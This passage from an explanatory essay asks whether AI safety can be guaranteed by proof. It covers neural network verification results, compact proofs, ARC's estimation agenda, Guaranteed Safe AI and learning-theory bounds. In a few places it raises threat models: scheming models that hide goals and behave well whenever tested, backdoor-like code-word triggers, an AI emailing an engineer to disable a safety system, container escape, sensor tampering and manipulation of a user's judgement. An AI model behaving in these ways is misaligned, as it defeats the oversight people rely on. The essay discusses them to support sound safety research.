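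Other set-ups give lower figures. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) summarises earlier work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who measured about 2 bits per weight. Capacity fell to 1 bit per weight when the model saw each fact only 100 times during training, and to about 0.7 when the weights were compressed to 4 bits each. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2 bits per weight for one adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers add to a finished model, though the adapter may be able to hold more. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small networks trained to memorise random labels stored just under 0.8 bits per weight. Capacity per weight therefore depends on the task, the length of training and how often the network sees each item.

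At 0.8 to 3.6 bits per weight, GPT-3 would have a capacity of 17 to 79 gigabytes. That is well below the 350 gigabytes it takes up on disk, but still millions of times the size of the training script.

How much a network can store, though, doesn't tell us what it has stored, and the same is true of brains. When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, the networks memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. Given more data, they memorised less about each passage and started to learn patterns that also helped with text they hadn't seen.

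Qiu and colleagues found a way to measure how much a network has taken from its data, whatever it could have held. They use two networks, a teacher that trains on real text and a student that starts out knowing nothing. At each step the student generates many samples of text at random, and the teacher picks one in such a way that its choices follow the teacher's own probabilities. The student then trains on the chosen sample. Anyone who has the student's starting point, the random seed and the list of choices can repeat the process and end up with exactly the same student. The list is therefore a description of the student, and its length is roughly

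Σ KL(Q_t ‖ P_t)

where Q_t and P_t are the teacher's and student's probabilities at step t, and KL measures in bits how far apart they are. If the two already agree, almost any sample will do and the choice costs next to nothing. The inequality charged for the whole of the training data, whereas this method charges only for what the teacher had to correct.

Qiu and colleagues trained language models on 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, which is close to the most efficient use of computing power. The models came to roughly 1 bit per weight, and the figure was lower for larger models. Across a hundredfold range of sizes, larger models also needed fewer bits in total than smaller ones to reach the same accuracy, so a bigger file doesn't have to mean a more complex model.

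These are upper limits, and they might still fall considerably. The method counts everything the student ever learned, including what it later forgot. It also describes the student, which is only an approximate copy of the teacher. Unpacking the description takes about as much computing as training a model in the usual way, which is the same drawback that AlphaZero's few kilobytes have. The method estimates how much a model has learned, but it doesn't make any of that knowledge easier to find.

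If synapses use as little of their capacity as the weights of these models, about 1 bit in 16, the estimate for the brain would fall from 59 terabytes to about 4, which is still several thousand times the size of the raw genome. But nobody knows whether the comparison holds, and judging by Landauer's figure, brains may use a far smaller share.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) distinguishes a language model's factual knowledge from its skills. Better training methods keep fitting the same skills into smaller models. According to earlier work that Li cites, the skill achievable at a given model size doubles about every three and a half months. Facts don't shrink like this. If a university could have been founded in any of 500 years, storing the right year takes about 9 bits, because it can't be worked out from other knowledge. Li tested open models with between 135 million and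 1.6 trillion weights on 1,400 questions, many of them very obscure. Scores rose steadily with size, and newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size.

A large share of a model's gigabytes may encode facts such as the founding dates of universities. A proof about the model's goals could leave these facts out, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to write one. Nobody has measured how many of the bits encode the goals, and the number could be small.

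## Can the behaviour of a finished learned model be proved safe?

A trained model's goals are somewhere in its weights, along with many unrelated facts, such as when universities were founded. People could ignore how training produced those weights and try to prove that no allowed input makes the model do anything they want to rule out.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. This theorem can seem to make it impossible to prove that a finished learned model's behaviour is safe.

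No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete a user's files, because such a checker would solve the halting problem. Someone could write a program that simulates a Turing machine and deletes the files only if the machine halts. The checker's answer for that program would show whether the machine halts, which no algorithm can determine for every machine.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works on all programs, but people can still prove properties of a particular program, such as a sorting routine. A neural network is much more limited than a Turing machine, since it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output and therefore always finishes. If its inputs have a limited length, there are finitely many of them, and in principle someone could test them all. An AI agent that runs indefinitely and keeps notes is closer to the programs Rice's theorem covers,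 but limiting its running time and memory makes the problem finite.

In practice there are far too many inputs. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows

50,257¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

prompts of just ten tokens. As *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out, a checker that can only feed inputs to a model and look at its outputs may have to try every one, because any prompt it skips could be the one that causes trouble. A feasible proof has to use what is inside the network.

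### Passing bounds through the layers

Neural network verifiers are programs that analyse a whole range of inputs at once. They calculate, layer by layer, how large or small each neuron's value could be.

Take a network with one input x, which can be anything from −1 to 1, and two neurons, a and b. As in many real networks, each neuron outputs zero when its own input is negative:

a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)
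y = a + b

Suppose the specification is that the output y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest kind of verifier tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Here both neurons range from 0 to 1, so it calculates that y is between 0 and 2, and the proof fails even though y never exceeds 1. For y to reach 2, a and b would both have to equal 1, which would require x to be positive and negative at the same time.

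Better verifiers keep track of how each neuron depends on x. Between −1 and 1, a is never above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and b is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels, and a few additions have proved the specification for infinitely many inputs.

In deep networks the straight lines fit less well, and the bounds get looser with each layer. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier picks a neuron and treats "outputs zero" and "outputs something positive" as separate cases, each with tighter bounds. But a network with 300 neurons could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, and no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case.

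### How far verifiers have got

Researchers compare these programs at a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 of them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting into cases. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. The table gives its results on five groups of questions.

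| Networks | Weights in each | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Sensible advice for given ranges of positions and speeds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same answer for paraphrases of a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same answer after tiny changes to a picture | 123 | 0 | 77 |
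| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | Same answer after tiny changes to a picture | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after changes to some or all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have improved a lot. When researchers first posed the collision-avoidance questions, verification took days for some and never finished for others. In 2026, three verifiers answered all 186 questions, taking less than two minutes on each.

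The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN answered every question about VGGNet-16, a network with 138 million weights, but failed on more than a third of those about transformers a thousand times smaller. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer questions and had left out the easy ones, while some of the VGGNet-16 questions changed only a single pixel. Still, transformers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, which makes their outputs hard to bound, and language models are transformers. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. But few of the properties in this set are known to be false, so it can't show whether a program wrongly reports proofs of false properties, and ACT gave wrong answers elsewhere.

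Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid example. The organisers hope eventually to require every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while real chips round their results.

Sometimes a proof fails because the property is false. α,β-CROWN refuted the property in 61 percent of the sentence questions, which were about whether a model recognises when a user asks if they are talking to a robot or asks for medical advice. Each question covered a box of numbers around the paraphrases of one sentence. Some points in the box don't correspond to any sentence, so a violation might never occur in conversation. The proofs also don't cover the much larger model that turned the sentences into numbers.

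Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. One classifier in the competition, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, named 57 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN could guarantee the answer for only 35 percent.

Researchers have started trying to prove things about language models, though only small ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, keeps the same most likely next token when the numbers that represent its input change very slightly. At one size of change, the method certified 40 percent of the samples. Its calculated error margins were sometimes too small, so the method doubles them. The doubled margins were large enough in all 450 tests, which is good evidence but not a proof. The changes were also probably much smaller than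 those caused by replacing one word with another.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) considered changes of wording. They verified parts of GPT-2 one layer at a time, because existing verifiers can't handle the whole model. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2 changed its predicted next token 21 percent of the time, so for those sentences nobody could prove that the prediction stays the same under rewording.

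### Finding the largest of four numbers

Most of the image questions concern small changes to one particular input, but a guarantee about a model's goals would have to cover its behaviour in general. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether a network's complexity prevents such proofs.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network had one layer and about 8,300 weights. There are only about 17 million possible inputs (64⁴), so the researchers could test every one, and they found that the networks were right on 99.92 percent of them on average. They then looked for proofs, shorter than this exhaustive check, that accuracy was at least a certain level. They measured the length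 of a proof by the amount of arithmetic needed to check it.

To shorten a proof, Gross and colleagues had to find out how the networks worked. A transformer uses attention to set how much each part of the input influences the output. These networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copied whichever number got the most. For networks of this form, they could prove that it's enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers. If the network is right on all such simplified versions of a sequence, it is right on the full sequence. That leaves roughly 64³, or 260,000, combinations to check.

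To shorten the proofs further, they replaced parts of the network with simple approximations and assumed the worst case for the remainder. They tried 102 strategies in all. The table shows five, with results averaged across the 151 networks.

| Proof strategy | Operations to check | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
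| Group the smaller numbers and bound the parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also approximate one path through the network, with crude error bounds | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by a further factor of 16 loses another 25 points.

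Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers are still needed to describe a network's behaviour, given the structure that each proof assumes. The count was about a billion for the proof that tries every input, 16,000 for the second proof, and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shorter ones, so the shorter proofs relied on more understanding. The accuracy of that understanding also mattered. Some proofs replaced the attention pattern with a single simple trend. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was better for networks that followed the trend more closely.

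The main obstacle was that small errors accumulated. Each approximation was nearly right, but the network multiplies several matrices together, and the researchers couldn't explain why the leftover errors didn't reinforce one another. Without an explanation, a proof has to allow for the possibility that they do. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors, each either +1 or −1. If the signs are effectively random, the errors will typically add up to about 100. Without a proof that the signs aren't all the same, the guaranteed bound is 10,000. In one case, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

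These results suggest that unexplained structure makes proofs long, and that a network's size matters less. This is encouraging, since a large network with a simple explanation could have a short proof. But these networks are about 20 million times smaller than GPT-3 and do a job that takes one line of code, and the useful proofs that took the least computation still lost nearly a third of their accuracy. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel. A later paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations of how networks work, since a better explanation gives a shorter proof or a tighter bound. Proofs can be used this way even if no large model is ever proved safe.

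### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead of bounding the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their project, has made this its main line of research. Its researchers look for heuristic explanations, which treat quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason to connect them. On this assumption, the 10,000 errors add up to about 100, as they usually would. A heuristic explanation therefore gives an estimate, which can be wrong.

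ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes how such estimates could make AI safer. Suppose a program can recognise catastrophic outputs, and engineers want to know how often a model produces one. Testing is hopeless if the answer is once in 10¹⁸ tries. But suppose that an output counts as catastrophic only when three separate conditions hold, that each holds one time in a million, and that the model's structure makes them independent. Then the probability is

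10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

and about three million tests are enough to estimate it, rather than 10¹⁸. Engineers could then train the model to bring the estimate down, without ever seeing a catastrophe.

ARC has turned this hope into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Roughly, every network should have an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of its weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output with

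(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. Random testing achieves the same accuracy in that time. With ε = 0.01, for example, both methods get the equivalent of 10,000 runs. To stop the explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC requires this accuracy on average over many different questions about the network.

The algorithm must also reason from the network's structure, and may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose its only information is that the average output should be about 0, and it then tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A statistician would guess that the average is 1. ARC's algorithm would adjust its estimate only for those hundred inputs, so the estimate would stay very close to 0 until an explanation showed why the output is always 1. This restriction matters because a model that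 conceals its goals could behave well on every input that anyone tests. ARC has no exact definition of this kind of reasoning, so the conjecture isn't yet fully mathematical.

The explanations also do not have to make sense to people. They could be as long and unreadable as the network, since only the algorithm has to use them. ARC therefore does not rely on a simple theory of what a model has learned.

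So far the method works best on networks with random weights. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of such networks more efficiently than random testing, and has launched a public contest to find a better one. Trained networks are harder because training adds a lot of structure. *Low probability estimation*, by Jacob Hilton of ARC, describes methods that use a model's internals to estimate the probability of rare outputs better than simple random testing does.

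In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher proposes recording a network's structure as training creates it, because recovering it afterwards might be impossible. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If a network's weights can obscure its workings in the same way, nobody could explain the finished network from its weights alone. AlphaZero can be described in a few kilobytes, but unpacking that description takes an enormous amount of computing. He suggests that the explanation of AlphaZero might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. He admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

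*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a more specific worry about models that scheme, meaning that they pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. An explanation of limited length has to leave things out. It could safely omit most details that don't affect the model's performance in training, but it must include a hidden plan, which may not affect performance either. The critic could not see how to ensure this. In a 2026 comment, someone who had returned to ARC reported much clearer answers but didn't promise that they were more comforting.

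### Nobody can define harm precisely

Even a perfect verifier needs a specification. The specifications for the picture classifiers start with a picture that someone has already labelled and require the same answer for slightly different pictures, so they don't need to define a cat. The largest of four numbers has an exact definition, but nobody knows how to write one for harm.

One difficulty is that harm depends on what happens after the model produces its output. The same paragraph about a poison could help a doctor or a murderer, so a list of forbidden sentences would ban useful answers and still miss harmful ones. People also disagree about what counts as harm, and often change their minds when they see the consequences.

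ARC's plan needs a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world by how good they are. The function must be well defined, but it can be far too slow to run. The ARC researcher calls specifying it the most neglected part of the agenda. In the version he finds most plausible, the AI keeps its user safe, helps them learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgement. The AI could then score well by influencing that judgement. He regards it as an unsolved technical problem to specify the difference between making the world better and making the user believe that it is better.

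Engineers could instead use a language model as the judge, as ARC suggests for a first version of its catastrophe detector. The judge is a network with known weights, so they would have something exact to prove theorems about. But such a theorem would show only that the judge never flags the model's outputs as harmful. A model more capable than the judge might satisfy the theorem by finding harmful outputs that the judge misses.

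### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues set out the most ambitious plan for safety by proof, which addresses the consequences of outputs directly. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be a probability, such as less than one chance in a million of an unacceptable effect. Dalrymple and colleagues compare dangerous AI to critical infrastructure and argue that developers should have to show that their systems are safe.

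One set of questions in the verification competition is a small version of this. The networks predict how to run a power grid. Their designers attached equations that calculate whether each prediction would overload a line, push a voltage out of range or break other physical limits. The equations serve as the world model and the limits as the specification. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 questions, proving the property in 62 of them. The designers acknowledge that the variations in demand they tested don't exactly follow physical laws.

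Critics doubt that such proofs can cover the dangers people worry about most. In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols, and that people will not get strong guarantees about the physical world, only about rough approximations of it. Good equations exist for a power grid, but the world model for an AI that gives advice would have to predict what people do with the advice. A proof also doesn't cover anything the world model leaves out. If the model of the grid doesn't include email, the proof can't rule out that the AI will email an engineer and persuade them to switch off a safety system.

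Supporters can reply that a narrow task needs only a narrow model, and that wide margins of error can make up for some ignorance. This defence is reasonable for a system that controls a grid and has no other way to affect the world, but much weaker for a general assistant, which is useful because it affects the world in ways that nobody listed beforehand.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, has tested the idea in a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. ARIA originally planned to fund a dedicated team to develop the machine learning that the approach needs. According to an interview (ARIA, 2025), it dropped this part shortly before applications closed because ordinary commercial models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to supply many of the required abilities anyway. The programme put more effort into tools for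 writing models, specifications and proofs.

Nora Ammann has since taken over as director and set out a revised plan for the programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a shift towards practical applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight new projects that test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in everyday use are correct. The targets range from programs that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android phones.

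These are sensible targets, since engineers can specify software and chips much more precisely than they can specify harm. A proof that an AI agent can't get out of its container would be valuable whatever goals the agent has. But it would only prove a limit on what the agent can do. It wouldn't prove that the agent's goals are good, so it falls short of steering by proof.

### Proofs written by AI

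Dalrymple's bet on ordinary models looks well founded. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Andreas Maier, December 2026) describes OpenAI's proof about the number of operations needed to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. The usual method takes about n log n operations for n numbers. In the standard model of such calculations, which allows only adding numbers and multiplying them by constants, OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough and that no method can do better. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Like the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it shows that AI can now produce formal proofs that experts would once have taken years to find, if they found them at all.

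This eases the shortage of labour. Formal proofs used to be so tedious to write that engineers reserved them for small, critical programs. AI can also build the verification tools. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used Anthropic's Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition, in two months. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 questions, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN. If verifiers start to produce proofs in a language like Lean, people won't need to trust the verifier's code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

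AI might also find explanations of trained networks that people have missed, including reasons why small errors cancel. But if a network has no short explanation, even a very skilled prover won't find a short proof. Better provers also cannot prove properties that are false, such as GPT-2 giving the same prediction for every paraphrase.

People still have to supply the specification. The Fourier transform theorem was a good target for AI because mathematicians had already agreed on what counts as an operation. Lean checks that a proof establishes the stated theorem, but people have to decide whether that theorem is the one they need. If someone specified sorting only as "no number is larger than the one after it", a program that always returned an empty list would provably meet the specification. The missing requirement is easy to spot in this case, but nobody has a complete list of requirements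 for avoiding harm against which to check a specification.

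## Can guarantees be proved about the learner instead of what it learns?

People could also prove that the learner does well in every environment of some class. If the real environment belongs to that class, any model the learner produces must do well there, even if nobody understands its weights. A short learner should help, because the proof would have to cover about ten kilobytes of code rather than 350 gigabytes of weights.

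Mathematicians have proved many guarantees of this kind in learning theory, the study of when learning from data works. But the length of the learner hardly appears in them.

### Occam bounds

Suppose a model answers questions and each answer is either right or wrong. Its training error is the fraction it gets wrong on n training examples, and its true error is the fraction it would get wrong on new examples from the same source. If someone picked the model before seeing the data, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most

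e^(−2nε²)

A learner picks its model after seeing the data, though, and with enough models to choose from, some will fit the examples by luck. To allow for this, we can divide a small total risk δ among all possible models, giving a model of L bits a share of δ × 2^(−L). The shares add up to no more than δ, provided that no model's description is the beginning of another's. Setting the chance above equal to a model's share and solving for ε gives

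true error − training error ≤ √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every model at once, including the one the learner picks. Theorists call it an Occam bound because it is tighter for models with shorter descriptions.

A 1-gigabyte model has L = 8 × 10⁹. To guarantee a gap of at most 1 percentage point, the learner needs

n ≈ (8 × 10⁹ × 0.693) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 2.8 × 10¹³

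examples. The choice of δ barely matters, since a risk of one in a million adds only 14 to a numerator of 5.5 billion. But 28 trillion independent examples is a lot. The language model that Morris and colleagues used as an illustration trained on 7 terabytes of text, which would be only a quarter of the required number even if every character counted as an independent example. Compression helps. A 1-gigabyte file holds 500 million weights at two bytes each, and if the model came to 1 bit per weight, as Qiu and colleagues found for theirs, 1.7 trillion examples would be enough.

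L is the length of the learned model, not of the learner. The model can be described as "what this ten-kilobyte script produces from this data", but that description has to include the data. If each example takes at least one bit to record, L is at least n, and the bound on the gap is at least √(ln 2 / 2), or about 59 percentage points, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless.

Testing the trained model on fresh examples is an easier way to get the same guarantee. The model is fixed once training ends, so the term with L disappears from the bound. About 69,000 fresh examples are enough to limit the gap to 1 percentage point, with a one-in-a-million risk of exceeding it, however large the model is. Occam bounds help to explain why simple models generalise, but they are a poor way to certify a particular model.

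Both methods cover only the average error on examples from the same source as the training data. A model that misbehaves whenever it reads a certain code word would pass if the word appeared only once in a million examples. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel who works on AI alignment, regards the lack of guarantees for data from other sources as a serious problem for systems that learn by imitating people. In an interview with Will Petillo, she said that an AI able to defend humanity against dangerous AIs would need superhuman skill at modelling the world and making plans. Human writing contains no examples of that skill, so the system would have to generalise far beyond its training data, and it's unclear whether it would still behave well.

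### Predicting any world that a program can generate

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff found a learner with a much broader guarantee. It gives every program p that could be generating its observations a weight of 2^(−|p|), where |p| is the program's length.

The guarantee is easiest to see in a world without chance. At each step, every program predicts the next digit, and the learner picks the digit with more total weight behind it, then discards every program that was wrong. Each mistake therefore removes at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1, and the shortest program that generates the world, which is K bits long, always keeps its weight of 2^(−K). So the learner can make at most K mistakes, however long it runs.

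If the world involves chance, the programs give probabilities and the learner averages them. The bound becomes

Σ E[(M_t − μ_t)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

where μ_t is the true probability that digit t is a 1, M_t is the learner's estimate, and K(μ) is the description length of the process that generates the digits. For a world of 1,000 bits, the total on the right is 347. The learner's estimate can be off by more than 0.1 about 35,000 times on average, and after that it stays close to the truth forever.

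This has much of what people hope to get from the genome argument. The learner takes a paragraph to describe, the theory is clean, and the guarantee covers every computable world. But nobody can run the learner, because that would require working out what every possible program eventually does. The guarantee also depends on the world's complexity rather than the learner's. If the shortest description of the world takes a gigabyte, the learner may make billions of mistakes.

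The bound also doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. A program that predicts perfectly for years and then gives one false answer at a critical moment uses very little of the error the bound allows.

### Regret and irreversible mistakes

Solomonoff's learner only observes. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the idea to agents, which also act, with a model called AIXI. AIXI picks the actions that lead to the most reward on average across all computable worlds, again giving simpler worlds more weight. No agent can achieve a higher average, but AIXI may still do badly in a particular world.

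To rule this out, theorists try to prove limits on regret, which is how much reward an agent loses by not knowing its environment from the start. Over T rounds,

R_T = T × V* − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where V* is the average reward per round that the best strategy could get with full knowledge, and r_t is the reward the agent gets in round t. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than T. If it grows like √T, the average loss per round is about 1 percent of a unit of reward after 10,000 rounds and 0.1 percent after a million, ignoring constants.

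Regret is central to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to extend AIXI and existing learning theory into a general mathematical theory of agents. The eventual aim, according to *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for her research group CORAL, is to prove formally, under clearly stated assumptions, that methods of aligning AI work.

One gap concerns traps, which are mistakes an agent can't undo. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads permanently to a room where it gains a point every round, and the other to a room where it loses a point every round. If the agent can't tell which is which, no strategy guarantees low regret. The best it can do is flip a coin, and its expected regret over T rounds is then T, because it has a half chance of ending up in the worse room, where it does 2 points worse per round than in the better one.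 Most regret bounds assume there are no traps. Dropping the assumption also makes planning much harder. Even with a few simple hypotheses about the world, finding the plan with the best average outcome is NP-hard, which means no fast method works in every case unless P = NP.

Kosoy also describes worlds that are simple and free of traps but still slow to learn. In one, an agent at a terminal gets a reward only after it types the right password. A password of 40 binary digits adds 40 bits to the description of the world, but finding it can take 2⁴⁰ attempts (about a trillion). So a short description of the world doesn't guarantee fast learning, and any useful bound has to treat the password differently from knowledge that an agent can work out.

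### When the world is too big for the learner

The guarantees for Solomonoff's predictor also assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right. No real agent can count on this, since the world contains the agent and other agents at least as complicated. If Alice tries to predict Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates her, neither simulation ever finishes.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this problem, as she explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). Its hypotheses can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, one might be that every second digit in a sequence is 0, with no claim at all about the others. An ordinary Bayesian agent would have to assign probabilities to those other digits. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the whole set of probability distributions that fit the hypothesis and judges each action by its worst case.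 The value of action x under hypothesis h is

v_h(x) = min over P in h(x) of E_P[reward]

where h(x) is the set of distributions that h allows after x. The agent then picks the action with the highest value.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first small agent of this kind. In one test it chose between two slot machines whose odds could change every round for unknown reasons. Its only information was that the first machine paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always played the second, which guaranteed it an average payout of at least 0.4. It would have kept doing so even if the first machine had paid out more for a long time, because an opponent could have been raising those payouts to lure it into switching.

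In another test, one machine paid out 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, but in risky worlds the player occasionally lost 1,000 points on the 70 percent machine. The Bayesian agents started with an estimate of how common risky worlds were, while the infra-Bayesian agent prepared for the worse case. The table shows the results for agents that always took the action that looked best.

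| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided disaster without a good estimate, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about a hundred times higher than the Bayesian agent's, equal to the loss from playing the worse machine 99 times. The problems were also tiny, with every round starting afresh, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's regret still grows in proportion to time. The experiment shows that such an agent can be built, but not yet that it learns well.

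### What theorists had proved by late 2026

The theory is further along than the software. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves a regret bound of about √T for a broad class of games in which each hypothesis is a set of distributions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to a wider range of problems, including some where an action affects later rounds. But a learner with low regret can still need more computing power than anyone will ever have, and neither paper shows how to run these learners efficiently.

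Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a case where guarantees can be proved about the learner. In each round the learner picks an action, an opponent picks a distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows, and the learner sees an outcome and collects a reward. The possible actions form a ball, as do the possible outcomes. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the action and the outcome. The true hypothesis, which the learner doesn't know, is a set of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome.

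The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, around the combinations of action and average outcome it has seen so far, rather than working out the whole hypothesis. For each action it finds the worst outcome inside the ellipsoid, then plays the action whose worst outcome is best. These estimates tend to be optimistic, since the opponent may have options it hasn't used yet. If the average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner stretches the ellipsoid to include it. Each stretch increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about log T stretches. The rest of the time, the learner gets roughly the reward it predicted, which is close to V* or higher.

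In the first version, the learner repeated each action for a fixed number of rounds before checking for a surprise, and its regret over T rounds grew like T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from the researchers' notes, improved this to √T by having the learner react as soon as the evidence of a surprise is strong enough. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the regret over a million rounds from around 10,000 to around 1,000. No learner can improve on √T by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

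Kosoy and Pathak also proved that this case is close to the limit of what is feasible. The problem is NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (the many-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball. It is also NP-hard if the actions form a general shape with flat faces, or if the equations are slightly more complicated. In these cases, even an agent that knew the true hypothesis couldn't work out its best action quickly. They found another problem in which planning is easy but learning is still hard.

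Hardness results describe the worst case, and real-world problems may be easier. People, for example, learn with a brain that uses about 20 watts. But an AI that works in the world can make irreversible mistakes, its actions can have consequences that build up over years, and it needs far richer hypotheses than sets of linear equations. No one has an efficient learner with a guarantee for learning under these conditions. AI may now speed up research on such guarantees considerably, since it has already improved one of the main theorems.

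### A proposal for learning what a user wants

Even a perfect regret bound would only guarantee a high reward, and someone still has to define the reward. In the standard theory, the reward depends on what the agent observes. But people care about things they never observe, such as how many people suffer from malaria. An agent that can tamper with its own sensors could also get a high reward without helping anyone.

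Kosoy has a proposal for this, which she now calls computational superimitation. The AI would work out which computations the universe is running, find the ones that are agents, identify its user among them, infer the user's goals and then pursue those goals better than the user can.

To find agents, it needs a measure of agency. A policy π is a rule that determines what a system does given what it has observed. In simplified form, Kosoy's measure is

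g(π) = max over U of [min { K(π′) : π′ achieves U at least as well as π } − K(U)]

where U is a possible goal. The score is high if some goal has a short description but only long programs can achieve it as well as π does. A rock scores about zero, because a trivial program can do anything a rock does. The contrived goal "behave exactly like π" doesn't raise the score, because describing it takes about as many bits as describing π.

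This measure has the same weakness that description length has for AlphaZero. The few lines of code that play perfect chess barely count as an agent. A reader raised the problem of short programs that search exhaustively, and Kosoy agreed. She expects a realistic version of the measure to take computing time into account.

The AI could identify its user by starting up in a room with one person, who reads its output on a screen while it watches them through a camera. No other agent would so closely influence the AI and be influenced by it. The AI would infer goals only from the user as they were before it started to affect them, so it would gain nothing by manipulating them. This is a neat answer to a problem in ARC's plan, where an AI could influence the judgement it is supposed to satisfy.

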